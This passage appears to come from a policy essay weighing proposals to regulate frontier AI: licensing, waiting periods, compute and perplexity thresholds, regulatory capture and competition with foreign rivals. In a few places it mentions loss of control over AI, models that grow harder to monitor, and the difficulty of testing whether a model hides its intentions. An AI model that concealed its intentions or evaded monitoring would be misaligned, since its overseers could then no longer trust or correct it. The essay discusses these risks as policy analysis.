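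Car emissions are much easier to regulate than AI models, though. An inspector can measure exhaust in grams per mile with a standard test, while nobody has an equally good measure of how much a model helps someone build a weapon. A classifier also has to work against attackers who look for ways around it, which a catalytic converter does not. And engineers had good reason to think that cleaner exhaust was possible, whereas very short texts may never carry a reliable watermark, whatever deadline the law sets.

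Delay is also more harmful in some AI cases. Five extra years of dirty cars harmed many people, but regulators could see the harm building up and still reduce it. Five years without safeguards to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons might include a disaster that no later rule could repair. A deadline after release is therefore reasonable for watermarks and similar tools, but a poor choice for safeguards against the most dangerous abilities.

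### What the developers propose

Anthropic wants government to have the power to stop dangerous releases. The company's Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need technical tests before they carry passengers. Anthropic's proposal covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government would do the testing.

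The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold would exclude very few frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the computation used to train GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice that threshold. The financial thresholds would be the main reason small companies are exempt. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

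Belfield also explains why proposals keep using computing power, even though it is only a rough guide to danger. Regulating abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they know beforehand how much computing power they plan to use. Under his own plan, developers would at first notify the government before a large training run, and could later need official approval both before training and before release.

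The comparison with aircraft leaves open what should happen to a model if the regulator doesn't act. An aircraft can't carry passengers until the regulator certifies it, but if the government only has the power to block a model, the model goes on sale unless the agency acts in time. A small or badly led agency would therefore delay every launch if models needed certification, and stop almost none if it only had the power to block them. Anthropic suggests that governments could start with a lighter approach and tighten it as models improve and more qualified testers become available.

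Either version would have to be fast. In 2024 Belfield expected each leading company to train a frontier model only once or twice a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, seven weeks later. If each review took three months and reviews ran one at a time, a company releasing a model every seven weeks would build up a queue. An agency could keep up by doing a full review only when a model is clearly more capable than the last one it approved.

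In November, Amodei added the waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tries to estimate how much waiting periods would slow AI progress, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in total. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

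Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down enough for safety work to keep up, and hoped for "an extra year or two". On the estimate above, a 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that. The exact figure deserves little trust, since it comes from one model of something that has never happened, but the reasoning behind it is convincing. Adding up the waits overstates the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes there might be six more generations of Claude before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the estimated delay, and Häggström considers even that hopelessly short.

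The wait may still be worth having for a different purpose, since two or three months is long enough to find some faults in a new model before they affect the next one. To make sure someone looks for them, the law could require a company to publish what it checked and let the agency extend the wait if those checks were poor. Outsiders also need to be able to confirm that the company is waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check this, and Amodei wants the law to require them too.

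OpenAI would require companies to prove their safeguards before their models reach each capability threshold. At the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI chose this requirement because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Amodei's essay contains a similar idea, in which an agency would set the thresholds, but according to Diario TI he gives no values for them.

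OpenAI's suggested measure of ability, perplexity, can be calculated exactly. Take a passage of *N* tokens, and let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next at position *i*. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better predictions. But companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the score. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, with a natural logarithm of −1,000. One model divides the passage into 500 tokens, so its perplexity is *e*², or about 7.4. The other divides it into 400, so its perplexity is *e*^2.5, or about 12.2. Only the first would fall below a shared threshold of 10, even though both predict the passage equally well.

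Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens easily solves that problem. It is harder to find a test passage that no company's model was trained on, and to keep it secret while letting every company use it. Perplexity also misses what a model gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a regulator could use it to decide when to look more closely, but shouldn't rely on it alone to decide whether a model may go ahead.

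The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further than either company, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. This reverses the readiness trigger, because advanced development could not resume until the law was ready. It would also reverse the incentive to stall. AI companies would want Congress to finish the rules quickly, while anyone who preferred the pause could try to keep Congress from agreeing on them.

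### Who would write and apply the rules

Critics suspect that the companies proposing these rules would benefit from them. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The financial thresholds partly address this concern, because a start-up would fall below them. But a fast-growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival to the leaders. The government could reduce that problem by paying for the company's first review.

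Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry about a second kind of capture, in which companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. Amodei's proposal would address part of this problem well by keeping companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with every rule, so official approval wouldn't protect them in court. Liability gives much less protection against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

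Companies can also follow a rule without taking it seriously. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps its own policy alongside it. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that an unwilling company couldn't get round. His doubt is a strong argument for letting evaluators inspect the work itself.

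Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that Anthropic will really support such a law. He says that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. To test the company's support, he suggests writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. The proposal can be good whatever the company's motives, but those motives affect which parts of it are likely to remain in the final text.

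### When nobody can measure the danger

Westover and Sheffield object more fundamentally that judging models one at a time is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. If they are right, capability thresholds and official approval both depend on unreliable tests.

This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. A tester can check fairly well whether a model can break into a computer, because the attack either succeeds or fails. It is much harder to test whether a model is hiding its intentions. A law could address this difference by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's policy did from October 2024. That would be expensive, but it would give companies a reason to pay for better tests, much as the 1970 law gave carmakers a reason to pay for better engines.

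Agencies will still set some thresholds too high or too low. OpenAI admits that interpreting the standards will require judgment. Karnofsky's argument for early drafts applies to thresholds too, provided that an agency can correct them within weeks. The agency should also have to explain each change publicly, since a company under pressure will ask for a higher threshold just as its model is about to reach the old one.

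### Foreign rivals

Many people think a slower country would lose to a faster one. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gives a slowdown "zero chance" and doubts that even American companies would all take part. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models from theft, so that the United States can delay somewhat without falling behind. thezvi agrees, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

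Whether a duty favours foreign rivals depends on what it applies to. In 1975 an imported car had to meet the same limits as one built in Detroit, so the rule didn't favour foreign carmakers. The same is true of a duty that applies to everyone who sells a model in a country. A waiting period for internal research gives foreign laboratories an advantage, because they can ignore it and keep all the benefit of their research. Neither kind of rule does much about weights that someone publishes abroad. A government that worries about rivals therefore has little reason to oppose duties on release, but more reason to seek an international agreement before it imposes long delays on training.

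The length of the delay also matters. If a country is six months ahead, a single wait of 60 days uses up at most a third of its lead, and less if research continues with older models. Repeated waits could use up the rest. An agency could shorten the waits if a foreign rival caught up, but companies would then have a strong incentive to exaggerate what foreign rivals can do.

### The cost of waiting

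Waiting for safeguards also delays a model's benefits. In the invented case, approval kept strangers safe but made every customer wait 15 months, though the great majority would never have faked a photograph. If a model that helps to develop medicines were delayed that long, some patients might die in the meantime.

Amodei worries about slow regulation in medicine. He says that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American and European regulators, and he fears that AI will produce more good candidates than the agencies can handle. Yet he offers drug and aviation regulation as models for AI. He defends the difference by arguing that AI itself brings new dangers quickly, while its medical uses mostly fall under rules written when progress was slower. That is reasonable, but an AI agency could become as slow as the ones he wants to reform.

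Legislators can limit the problem when they write the law by restricting approval to a few catastrophic risks, as Anthropic proposes, and giving the agency a deadline for each decision. They also have to specify what happens if the agency misses a deadline. An ordinary model could then be released, but one that has already failed a serious test should stay blocked until the agency decides. Vetted users could have access during the review, so that hospitals and network defenders wouldn't have to wait for a classifier designed to stop misuse by others.
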